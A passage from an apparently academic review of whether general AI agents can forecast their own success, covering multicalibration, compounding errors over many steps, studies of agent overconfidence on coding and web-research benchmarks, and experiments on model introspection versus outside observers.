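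Each graded task is evidence about every group it belongs to, so many groups can share the same data. Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions describe each task, and each question divides the tasks in half, giving 40 overlapping groups. By a standard statistical bound, about 3,000 graded tasks are enough for 95% confidence that all 40 estimated success rates are within 5 points of the true rates. But the twenty questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and nearly all of these will contain none of the 3,000 tasks. A forecaster can therefore be right about the success rates of all 40 groups and still be badly wrong about the rate for a particular combination.

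Rare groups remain expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that the number of graded cases their algorithm needs grows no faster than

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the share of cases in the smallest group. By this formula, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement, whereas shrinking the smallest group from 10% of cases to 0.1% multiplies it by a thousand. A thousand separate domains have no tasks in common, so each one needs results of its own.

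Later algorithms need less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the minimum amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four. However, this result weights each group's error by the group's share of cases, so a domain that receives 0.1% of requests can add at most 0.001 to the total, even if every forecast in it is wrong.

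Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to four language models with up to 13 billion parameters, starting from P(True), each model's rating of its own answer. They grouped prompts by either clustering similar ones or asking the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt involved mathematics. The original algorithm tended to overfit by correcting for chance patterns in small groups, so they made it work on larger sets of answers and stop early. The table shows the average squared gap between confidence and success for some topics in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. The middle column shows results for a correction that applies one formula, with two fitted numbers, to every answer regardless of group.

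| Topic | Uncorrected | One correction for all topics | Corrections by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

Before any correction, the typical error was about 42 points in ethics and 15 points in history, so the models' calibration was uneven in a way that an average would hide. Over all sixteen topics, the mean squared gap fell from 0.091 to 0.027 with a single correction and to 0.023 with corrections by group, so most of the miscalibration was apparently common to all the topics. Corrections by group might have helped more if the groups had matched the topics, but the groups were based on the models' answers to the yes-or-no questions.

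### Uneven ability

Results in one group say something about a new task only if the agent tends to pass or fail similar tasks together. Suppose an agent passes a share p of its tasks, and take pairs of tasks that look alike. If r is the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair, then

P(passes the second | passed the first) = p + r(1 − p)

When the success rate p is 60% and the correlation r between outcomes on two tasks is 0.8, success on one task raises the chance of success on the other to 92%. When r is 0.1, the chance rises only to 64%, so the first result is little help in predicting the second.

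Among people, r is high for tasks that build on each other. Somebody who can solve differential equations can almost always add fractions, so an examiner learns a lot from a few hard questions. Language models break this pattern. Fang and colleagues' 2026 survey described models that handle advanced reasoning but are unreliable at counting. Liu and colleagues report a similar case from work by Marjanović and others, in which DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that solves difficult problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, could not tell how long its reasoning was.

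Self-assessment is uneven too. The probe trained on trivia failed on word problems, and Cacioli found differences between subjects. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Sha and others in which the smallest reasoning models in some families were better than the larger ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That study used only digit-manipulation tasks, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

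If an agent's ability is uneven, an accurate profile has to group tasks narrowly, which leaves few results in each group. An evaluator can measure how serious this problem is by estimating r for pairs of tasks that the agent, or a person, judges to be similar. None of these experiments did so, and several used small models. They show that surprising gaps exist, but not how often a broad agent would encounter them.

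### Tasks in use differ from tasks tested

Evaluators tend to choose tasks they can grade, so evaluation tasks differ from the tasks users need done. These differences are of two kinds, which call for different remedies.

An agent's overall success rate can change when only the mix of tasks changes. Suppose 90% of the test tasks are short and 10% are long, and the agent passes 90% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Its test score is 85%. If users send equal numbers of short and long tasks, its success rate falls to 65%. An agent that keeps separate rates for short and long tasks can calculate the new overall rate from the new mix, without any new results.

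The success rates within the groups can also change. The users' short tasks might depend on private code that the model never saw in training, so that it passes only 70% of them. Its overall rate would then be 55%, which the test results would not have revealed. To find out, somebody has to grade work from actual use. An operator can do this for a system with one job by checking a sample of recent cases, but for a system that works in a thousand domains, the sample has to be large enough to detect a change in any of them.

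Users may also give an agent tasks closer to the limit of what it can do. If it writes short scripts well, they will probably start asking for longer ones, so most of its record will come from tasks easier than those it now receives.

Unfamiliar tasks seem to make self-assessment worse, as they did for the trivia-trained forecasts of Kadavath and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite two further studies in which models had particular difficulty predicting their performance on difficult or unfamiliar tasks. *I-CALM* suggests that unfamiliarity also explains the poor results in law and engineering, although those subjects may simply be harder to judge. Multicalibration does not help here, because, as Detommaso and colleagues note, its guarantees apply to prompts like those in the calibration data and not to prompts designed to defeat it.

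### Missing verdicts

Nobody determines whether a general agent succeeded at much of what people ask it to do. Suppose an agent learns the outcomes of 60% of its tasks and finds that it passed 80% of those. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if it failed all the others, to 88%, if it passed them all. More tasks would not narrow this range if the agent still learned only 60% of the outcomes.

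An agent with one job might reasonably assume that the tasks whose results it never learns resemble the rest. This is much less plausible for a broad agent, because whether it learns the result depends on the kind of task. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, but it may never become clear whether career advice was right. The agent's record of results will therefore contain a lot of programming and very little advice, however often people ask for it.

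Experiments also leave some kinds of output untested. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* assessed factual claims in long answers, but not subjective advice, creative writing or claims whose truth changes over time. The evidence contradicted only five of the factual claims, too few to learn much about when a model's confidence is misplaced.

A person or another model can supply the missing verdicts by judging the work, but the judge's mistakes don't average out. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. An agent that succeeds half the time will then appear to succeed 57.5% of the time, no matter how many tasks the judge reviews. A judge that shares the agent's misconceptions is worse, because it will accept the failures the agent is most likely to miss.

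Detommaso and colleagues assume that somebody has labelled a set of answers as good or bad, by whatever standard suits the purpose, so they don't have to define a good answer themselves. Confidence calibrated on these labels predicts how the labellers would have judged an answer. That is enough for trivia, but two investors may judge the same business plan differently, in which case the agent's competence depends on which investor is judging.

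### The case that breadth helps

The figure of 385,000 trials applies only if the thousand domains are unrelated, and they aren't. If an agent's success depends mainly on a few abilities, the agent needs to estimate only those, and results from any domain can help. Zhou and colleagues used 18 rubrics to predict whether language models would succeed on tasks outside the training data. Eighteen abilities are much easier to estimate than a thousand success rates, let alone 499,500 rates for pairs of domains.

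Errors in confidence can have common causes too. In Detommaso and colleagues' experiment, one formula removed about 70% of the average squared gap across sixteen topics, and corrections by group raised this only to about 74%. *I-CALM* found similar calibration across most subjects, which also suggests common causes. An agent that learns from its chemistry results that it is generally overconfident can therefore use this in law.

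Broad training may also teach a model to recognize difficult tasks, because it provides a variety of examples that a system with one job never gets. The training text includes exam questions, bug reports and arguments between experts, which contain a lot of information about what people get wrong. Some warning signs apply in almost any domain, such as an ambiguous request, an obscure name or a long chain of steps. Kadavath and colleagues trained models of different sizes to forecast their success on trivia alone. The larger models were better than the smaller ones at ranking new tasks by their chance of success, in all three kinds of task that the researchers compared across sizes. Training on four kinds of task also improved the ranking of word problems, which were not among the four.

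Finally, a broad agent can score better on self-knowledge than a specialist without knowing more about any particular task, because large differences between domains are easy to notice. An agent might state 95% confidence in domains where it passes 95% of tasks and 65% in domains where it passes 65%. Its AUROC is 0.73 over all tasks but 0.5 within each domain, because it can't tell which of a domain's tasks it will fail. Knowing its pass rate in each domain helps a manager decide which kinds of work to give the agent, but doesn't help a chemist who gives it only chemistry tasks.

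These arguments are strongest for ranking tasks and weakest for exact probabilities. For example, Kadavath and colleagues used more varied training, but the forecasts for word problems were still miscalibrated. General cues also indicate what is hard for most people or models, so they will not reveal the unusual gaps that make a system's ability uneven.

An experiment could test how far breadth helps by training three forecasters for the same agent, each on 10,000 graded tasks. The tasks would come from 5 domains for the first forecaster, 50 for the second and 500 for the third. Researchers would then test all three on 50 new domains, with at least 385 tasks in each. If breadth helps, errors in the new domains should shrink as the number of training domains grows, and AUROC should rise both within and across domains. If the obstacles dominate, forecasts should remain far too high in some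 domains and far too low in others, so that no single correction can fix them.

An experiment to test whether breadth hurts self-knowledge would have to include real requests, and experts would have to grade a random sample of the work that normally goes ungraded. Using only benchmark questions with answer keys would leave out two of the main reasons to expect breadth to hurt. Comparing a general agent with an equally accurate specialist in the same domain would also help, because otherwise a difference in self-knowledge might only reflect a difference in skill.

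## Tasks that combine skills or take many steps

An agent may know its success rate in every domain and still misjudge a task that draws on two of them. Writing a program that predicts reaction products, for example, requires both Python, where the agent passes 90% of its tasks, and organic chemistry, where it passes 30%. Even if each skill works as often in this task as it does alone, the agent's chance of success depends on how the failures overlap. It is 27% (0.9 × 0.3) if the failures are independent, 20% if the two skills never fail together, and 30% if Python fails only when chemistry does too.

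That is a fairly narrow range, but it assumes that combining the skills changes nothing. The program also requires the agent to represent molecules in code, which neither its Python record nor its chemistry record may have tested. In a task with many steps, later steps also have to work with whatever the earlier ones produced. The exact rule is

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given success at step 1) × …

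and an agent's record of separate tasks doesn't contain these conditional probabilities.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of such tasks. It would need a success rate of about 99% per step to complete 90% of them. If the steps are not independent, the completion rate can be anywhere from 0%, when exactly one step fails on every attempt, to 90%, when the steps always fail together. The table shows the completion rate under some simple assumptions. In every row, the average step still succeeds 90% of the time on the first try.

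| Assumption | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no checking | 35% |
| Steps succeed 99% of the time on half the tasks and 81% on the other half | 51% |
| A check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the agent redoes the step once | 75% |
| The same check, but redoing a failed step works only 30% of the time | 45% |
| The same check only at the end, with one fresh restart | 53% |
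| An agent on the wrong track has a 20% chance per step of getting back | 68% |

The errors in the second row are correlated because some tasks are easy at every step and others are hard at every step. Failures are therefore concentrated in the hard tasks, and the agent completes more of the easy ones. An agent that multiplied its average success rates would underestimate its overall completion rate and greatly overestimate its rate on the hard half, where it completes only 12% of tasks.

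Checking helps most when the agent can find an error early and has a good chance of fixing it. If a misconception caused the error, the agent will probably repeat it, which is why the figure falls from 75% to 45% in the fourth row. A check based on the same misconception would also catch fewer errors.

In the last row, the agent can recover from mistakes and only its position at the end matters, so it would still complete about 67% of tasks with a hundred steps. With independent steps and no recovery, it would complete about one in 38,000. To forecast its success on a long task, an agent therefore has to know how often it makes mistakes, how often it notices them and how often it can repair them.

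Small errors in self-assessment also compound over many steps. Suppose an agent estimates that it gets 99% of steps right, but the true figure is 95%. For a task with twenty independent steps, it will estimate an 82% chance of getting every step right, when the actual chance is 36%.

### Two skills in one task

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a benchmark of eight experiments on self-knowledge in language models. The third experiment tested whether models can forecast their success on tasks that combine skills from two of eight domains: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. It has 112 tasks, four for each of the 28 possible pairs of domains. Before each task, the model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it would answer correctly.

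According to Wang, all 16 models had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points. Wang also calculates a "compositional calibration error", which is meant to isolate the part of the problem that comes from combining skills:

compositional error = average of ( |c − s| − |c₁ − s₁| )

Here c is the model's confidence in a combined task and s is its success on it, while c₁ and s₁ are its confidence and success in the task's main domain alone. A positive value means the model's forecasts are further off for combined tasks than for single-domain ones. The values ranged from 0.43 to 0.76. Wang concludes that models "completely fail" to combine accurate self-knowledge in single domains into a forecast for combined tasks.

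The measure doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The number of results in the paper implies that each model attempted each combined task once, so s was presumably either 0 or 1. A model that had a 50% chance of success on every combined task, and stated exactly 50%, would be off by 0.5 every time. If s₁ is a success rate over many questions and the model also stated that rate exactly, its compositional error would be 0.5, which is well within the reported range. If s₁ is also a single result, the bias is smaller, but it remains whenever the combined tasks are less predictable than the single ones.

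The gap between confidence and accuracy avoids this problem, but it might be unrelated to combining skills. Suppose a model assigns 86% confidence to each of two parts and succeeds at each 73% of the time. If the parts are independent and the model multiplies correctly, it will assign 74% to the whole and succeed 53% of the time. Its overconfidence grows from 13 to 21 points even though it combined its estimates correctly. A clearer experiment would record the model's confidence in each part and in the whole, run every task many times, and compare the model's estimate for the whole with what its estimates for the parts imply.

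MIRROR is a preprint by a single author, and it contains other errors. It cites the study by Barkan and colleagues with the wrong authors and title. It reports this experiment for 16 models, but its list of models shows that one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not take part. It gives confidence intervals for only 12. Wang also wrongly treats a positive "MIRROR gap" in every model as evidence of overconfidence. The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and when it simply answers. An absolute difference can't be negative, and neither accuracy includes the model's confidence. The finding that models were overconfident on combined tasks is plausible given other studies, but the exact figures need replication.

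### Confidence during a long task

On a long task, an agent can revise its forecast as it works. Barkan and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require an agent to fix a reported problem in existing software. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 70 tool calls per task, which was almost always enough, and after each call asked the model how likely it was to succeed. A technical fault ruled out one task, leaving 499.

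Most of the models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about each task, contrary to the researchers' expectations. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. AUROC was significantly higher after the work than after the first tool call for only four models, all from OpenAI. For the Sonnet models, it rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because they quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Several of the Sonnet models again got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

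Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did the task, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the software but not run or change it. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In another condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

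| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted beforehand | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC beforehand | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every estimate was much too high on average. Gemini had the largest gap after review, predicting 77% success but achieving 22%. Its predictions beforehand were even worse. They gave nearly every task a 99% chance of success, so they barely distinguished one task from another.

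For all three models, estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after review, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimate beforehand was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. None of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

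Searching for bugs lowered the estimates, but for GPT it lowered them by about the same amount whether or not the patch worked. A simple recalibration formula reduced GPT's calibration error much further, from 0.42 to 0.01, though always stating 35% would do the same. For Gemini and Claude, the search lowered the estimates more on failed patches. That would improve discrimination between working and failed patches, but the differences could be due to chance.

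Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. The other models' estimates also fell, but by similar amounts on runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the declines did little to show which runs would succeed. When Claude reviewed the finished patch instead of the unfinished run, its average estimate rose back to 61%.

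These results seem to contradict those of Barkan and colleagues, whose Claude models grew more confident during a run. The studies differ in their tasks, their models and who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy to evaluate a run from outside and consider, among other things, whether it showed signs of confusion. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters, but the averages clearly depend on more than the task.

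### Why early confidence misleads

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. It used two sets of questions that require persistent browsing, one in English and one in Chinese, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Five open models attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated their confidence at every step.

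Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended in a correct answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60 at that point, and neither measures based on token probabilities nor classifiers that combined several signals did better. After 90% of the run, every measure was still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. The models were still overconfident, with average confidence at 65%, but they could separate right answers from wrong ones quite well.

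Li and colleagues explain the early failure by "path switching", in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. An agent was 70% confident when it began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors. By the time it added the Nobel Prize to the search, its confidence had dropped to 55%, but this search led to the right person. The 70% described an approach that the agent soon abandoned. Agents often switch paths in this way. Phrases like "let me try a different approach" appeared at least once in 87% of the runs on the English browsing questions, and 8.5 times per run on average.

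Confidence was barely correlated with success before an agent's last change of direction, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps afterwards. This supports the explanation less strongly than it seems to, because steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has more information. The correlation might therefore have risen without any changes of direction.

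A more informative comparison is with Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Agents change direction much less often there than in web research, perhaps because their commands leave behind files and settings that make it hard to start again. Halfway through a task, the three models tested had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for web research. This fits the explanation, although the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

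The final AUROC of 0.85 is also far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found when models reviewed patches. One likely reason is that a web researcher can check its answer against every clue in the question, whereas the patch reviewers could not run code. If so, an agent's ability to judge finished work depends heavily on the checks available to it, and a single AUROC for confidence after the task won't apply across domains.

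### Learning from whole runs

If no single step is a reliable guide, a forecaster might learn from the whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version of this Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It works as follows:

1. Record the probability the model gave to every token it wrote during the run.
2. Summarise these probabilities in 48 numbers, such as how much they vary within a step, how they change from one step to the next, their values at the first and last steps, and how many steps there were.
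3. Using runs with known outcomes, learn a weight for each number.
4. For a new run, add up the weighted numbers and convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

The last step uses the same S-shaped curve as item response theory. Because the method has so few weights to learn, it works with a few hundred graded runs. Larger neural networks gave more erratic results with that much data. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, three of which are shown in the table: short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each cell gives calibration error, then AUROC. The middle column uses only the token probabilities from the final step, after a simple rescaling.

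| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Final step only | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The method improved calibration much more than discrimination, especially on HLE. Its Brier score there was 0.09, the same score an agent that passes 10% of its tasks would get by always predicting a 10% chance of success. Much of the gain on HLE may therefore come from learning that the agent usually fails.

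That knowledge doesn't carry over well to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, it ranked runs on HLE as well as a version trained on HLE, with an AUROC of 0.645. But its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the version trained on HLE. Training on seven benchmarks together worked better. On an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tools, this version had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA (0.118 compared with 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686).

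The other approach is to train the agent itself to forecast the outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each task six times in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The model stated its confidence with every action, and training rewarded low Brier scores, which were calculated by comparing each stated confidence with the outcome of the whole attempt. Comparing it with whether the current action was correct would be harder, because there are often several good actions, and less useful, because what matters is whether the task gets done.

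The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the model completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement in calibration again came from learning the base rate. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, probably because failed attempts took more steps, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

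Discrimination also improved somewhat. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control version trained only to state its confidence in the right format. The 10% of early steps on which the model was most confident led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%.

An AUROC that pools all attempts can rise because the model gets better at identifying hard tasks or at detecting that a particular attempt is going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, the model had become better at identifying early which tasks it would fail, but not significantly better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. On TextWorld, another text game, it did get better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps. Each version was trained only once, so these differences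 between games may not recur if training is repeated.

A confidence score can also look informative only because it tracks how long the agent has been running, since an agent still working at step 40 is often stuck. In a separate test on recorded runs from three environments, the trained confidence had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better in two of the three, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Hathidara found that the trained confidence still contained some information after controlling for step number and output length, while the untrained confidence contained almost none.

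### When the tests are wrong

All these measurements compare an agent's confidence with a verdict that can be wrong. Programming benchmarks run tests to decide whether a patch works. If the tests require a detail that the task never mentioned, a correct patch may fail, and an agent that was rightly confident in it will look overconfident. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July, and the reliability of both benchmarks matters for the studies that used them.

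| Study | Benchmark | What decided success |
|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Tests |
| Kaddour and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Tests |
| Li and colleagues | Two browsing sets and HLE, with Terminal-Bench for comparison | For the main results, a model that compared answers with a key |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of questions and agent tasks | A model acting as judge |
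| Hathidara | ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop | The simulated environment |

If the tests reject a share f of correct patches and never accept a wrong one, then

measured success rate = true success rate × (1 − f)

If the tests rejected 20% of correct patches (f = 20%), GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would be about 44% rather than the measured 35%, and its overconfidence after review would fall from 38 percentage points to 29. Gemini's would fall from 55 points to about 50. To explain all of the overconfidence, the tests would have to reject 52% of GPT's correct patches, 56% of Claude's and 71% of Gemini's. Faulty tests could therefore explain some of the overconfidence, but probably not all of it.

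They would also make discrimination look worse, because some successes would be recorded as failures. If the faults were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.70 for GPT would appear as about 0.67 when f is 20%. Tests that are too lenient, like a judge that accepts failures, make overconfidence look smaller.

The web research results show a similar gap, and they don't depend on software tests. An agent with 77% confidence and a measured success rate of 31% would be calibrated only if the grading model had rejected 60% of the correct answers, despite having an answer key. The Sonnet models also became more overconfident as they worked, which faulty tests can't explain. Barkan and colleagues compared every estimate in a run with the same final verdict, so the increase came entirely from rising confidence.

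## Whether an agent knows itself better than an observer does

An agent that correctly gives itself a 30% chance on a chemistry task could have reached that figure in two ways. It might have detected something in its own state, such as having no memory of the reaction. Or it might have learned from its training text that language models usually do badly at such tasks, a forecast any well-informed observer could have made. The difference matters when an agent differs from other models, for example because it gained a skill in last week's update.

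Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own states that doesn't depend on observing oneself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize without watching themselves. The paper also describes a language model that only seemed to have privileged access. After writing a sentence, the model could report whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

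### The cross-prediction test

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) defines introspection partly by comparing a model with an observer. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. Under this definition, a model that learned from negative feedback that it is bad at three-digit multiplication is not introspecting, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the feedback.

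In their experiment, the observer received examples of the first model's behaviour instead of all its training data. The test ran as follows:

1. Give a model prompts, such as a number sequence to continue, and record a property of each answer, such as whether the number is even or what its second character is.
2. Train the model on 30,000 examples to predict these properties from the prompt, without writing out any reasoning.
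3. Train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.
4. Compare their predictions on six sets of prompts that neither saw in training.

Before training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The table shows the results for two of the models after training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
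|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

If GPT-4o had simply been better at the task, it would have won both comparisons. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it, but GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

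Another result is harder to explain by training data alone. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer to each prompt, yet the models also learned how likely their other answers were. For example, if a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Llama's average error on this task fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

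Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no examples of predictions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. An agent with this ability could notice some effects of an update before it had any new results.

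The advantage disappeared on other tasks. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their own responses, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in their own story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the property. That would be possible for one word, but probably not for a whole story or for an agent's tasks, which are much more like the story. Exact self-simulation takes more computation as the task grows.

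The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a question like "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate. Training on self-prediction did not consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training task, or on tasks such as coordinating with a copy of the same model.

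Forecasting success requires knowledge of the world as well as the self-knowledge these other predictions require. A model can predict the second letter of its answer just from what it would write, but that isn't enough to predict whether the answer is right, because a model with perfect access to its own false belief would still predict that its answer was right.

### Similar models predict each other

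A model might predict its own behavior better than an observer does just because it resembles itself more than the observer does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in their random initialization. If models have privileged access to themselves, a model should predict its own behavior better than one of these nearly identical models does.

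Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave the two sentences. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. They then calculated how strongly model A's answers correlated with model B's direct preferences, for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They used 294 sentence pairs, excluding those on which nearly all the models agreed.

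The models mostly gave correct answers, so they understood the questions. But even within a single model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation between a model and its twin. Once the analysis allowed for similarity between models, models agreed with themselves slightly less than expected. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continued a text, also found no advantage for a model predicting itself. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random words.

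These results conflict with those of Binder and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and models without that training also did poorly in the earlier study. The objection about similarity still applies, because GPT-4o and Llama differ substantially. A stricter test would be to train a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behaviour and check whether Llama still predicted itself better.

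The same problem affects a more recent positive result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, which made them less similar to the model they were explaining.

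*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but does not treat these experiments as showing that models are aware of how they process information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly argues that a model can predict a property of its output by computing that output as usual, without representing the computation. Either kind of access would help an agent track its competence if it made the agent's forecasts more accurate.

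### Predicting difficulty and refusals

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models on questions closer to the ones an agent faces. In one test, the model predicted which words it would associate with a given word. In another, it predicted whether it would answer or refuse each of about 1,000 requests. In the third, it ranked four exam questions by how difficult they would be for it. Questions it would get wrong counted as harder than those it would get right, and within each group, questions with longer answers counted as harder.

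OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model overall, scored 73%, compared with a guessing baseline that Ezra and colleagues put at 50%. It scored only 63% on associations. That may be worse than it looks, because most of the listed words did not appear in the models' own lists, so always answering "no" would have scored more than 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% on refusals, possibly in part because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

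In the difficulty test, large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%. Models that reason before answering did no better than comparable models that don't (68.3% and 68.7%), although they got more of the exam questions right. But the test measures knowledge of competence only indirectly, because the length of the answers decided the right order whenever a model got both questions right or both wrong. That would happen in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs for a model that answers 80% to 88% of the questions correctly, as the models in that comparison did.

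The benchmark also doesn't compare models with observers, so a score of 70% might come from detecting which questions are long or are hard for any model.

### The test applied to correctness

Several studies have since compared models with observers on questions closer to competence. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read the model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics.

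Over all the questions, a model's own activations were generally no more informative than those of the best observer. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so an observer could do well just by detecting whether it would succeed itself. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activations had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but no advantage in mathematics.

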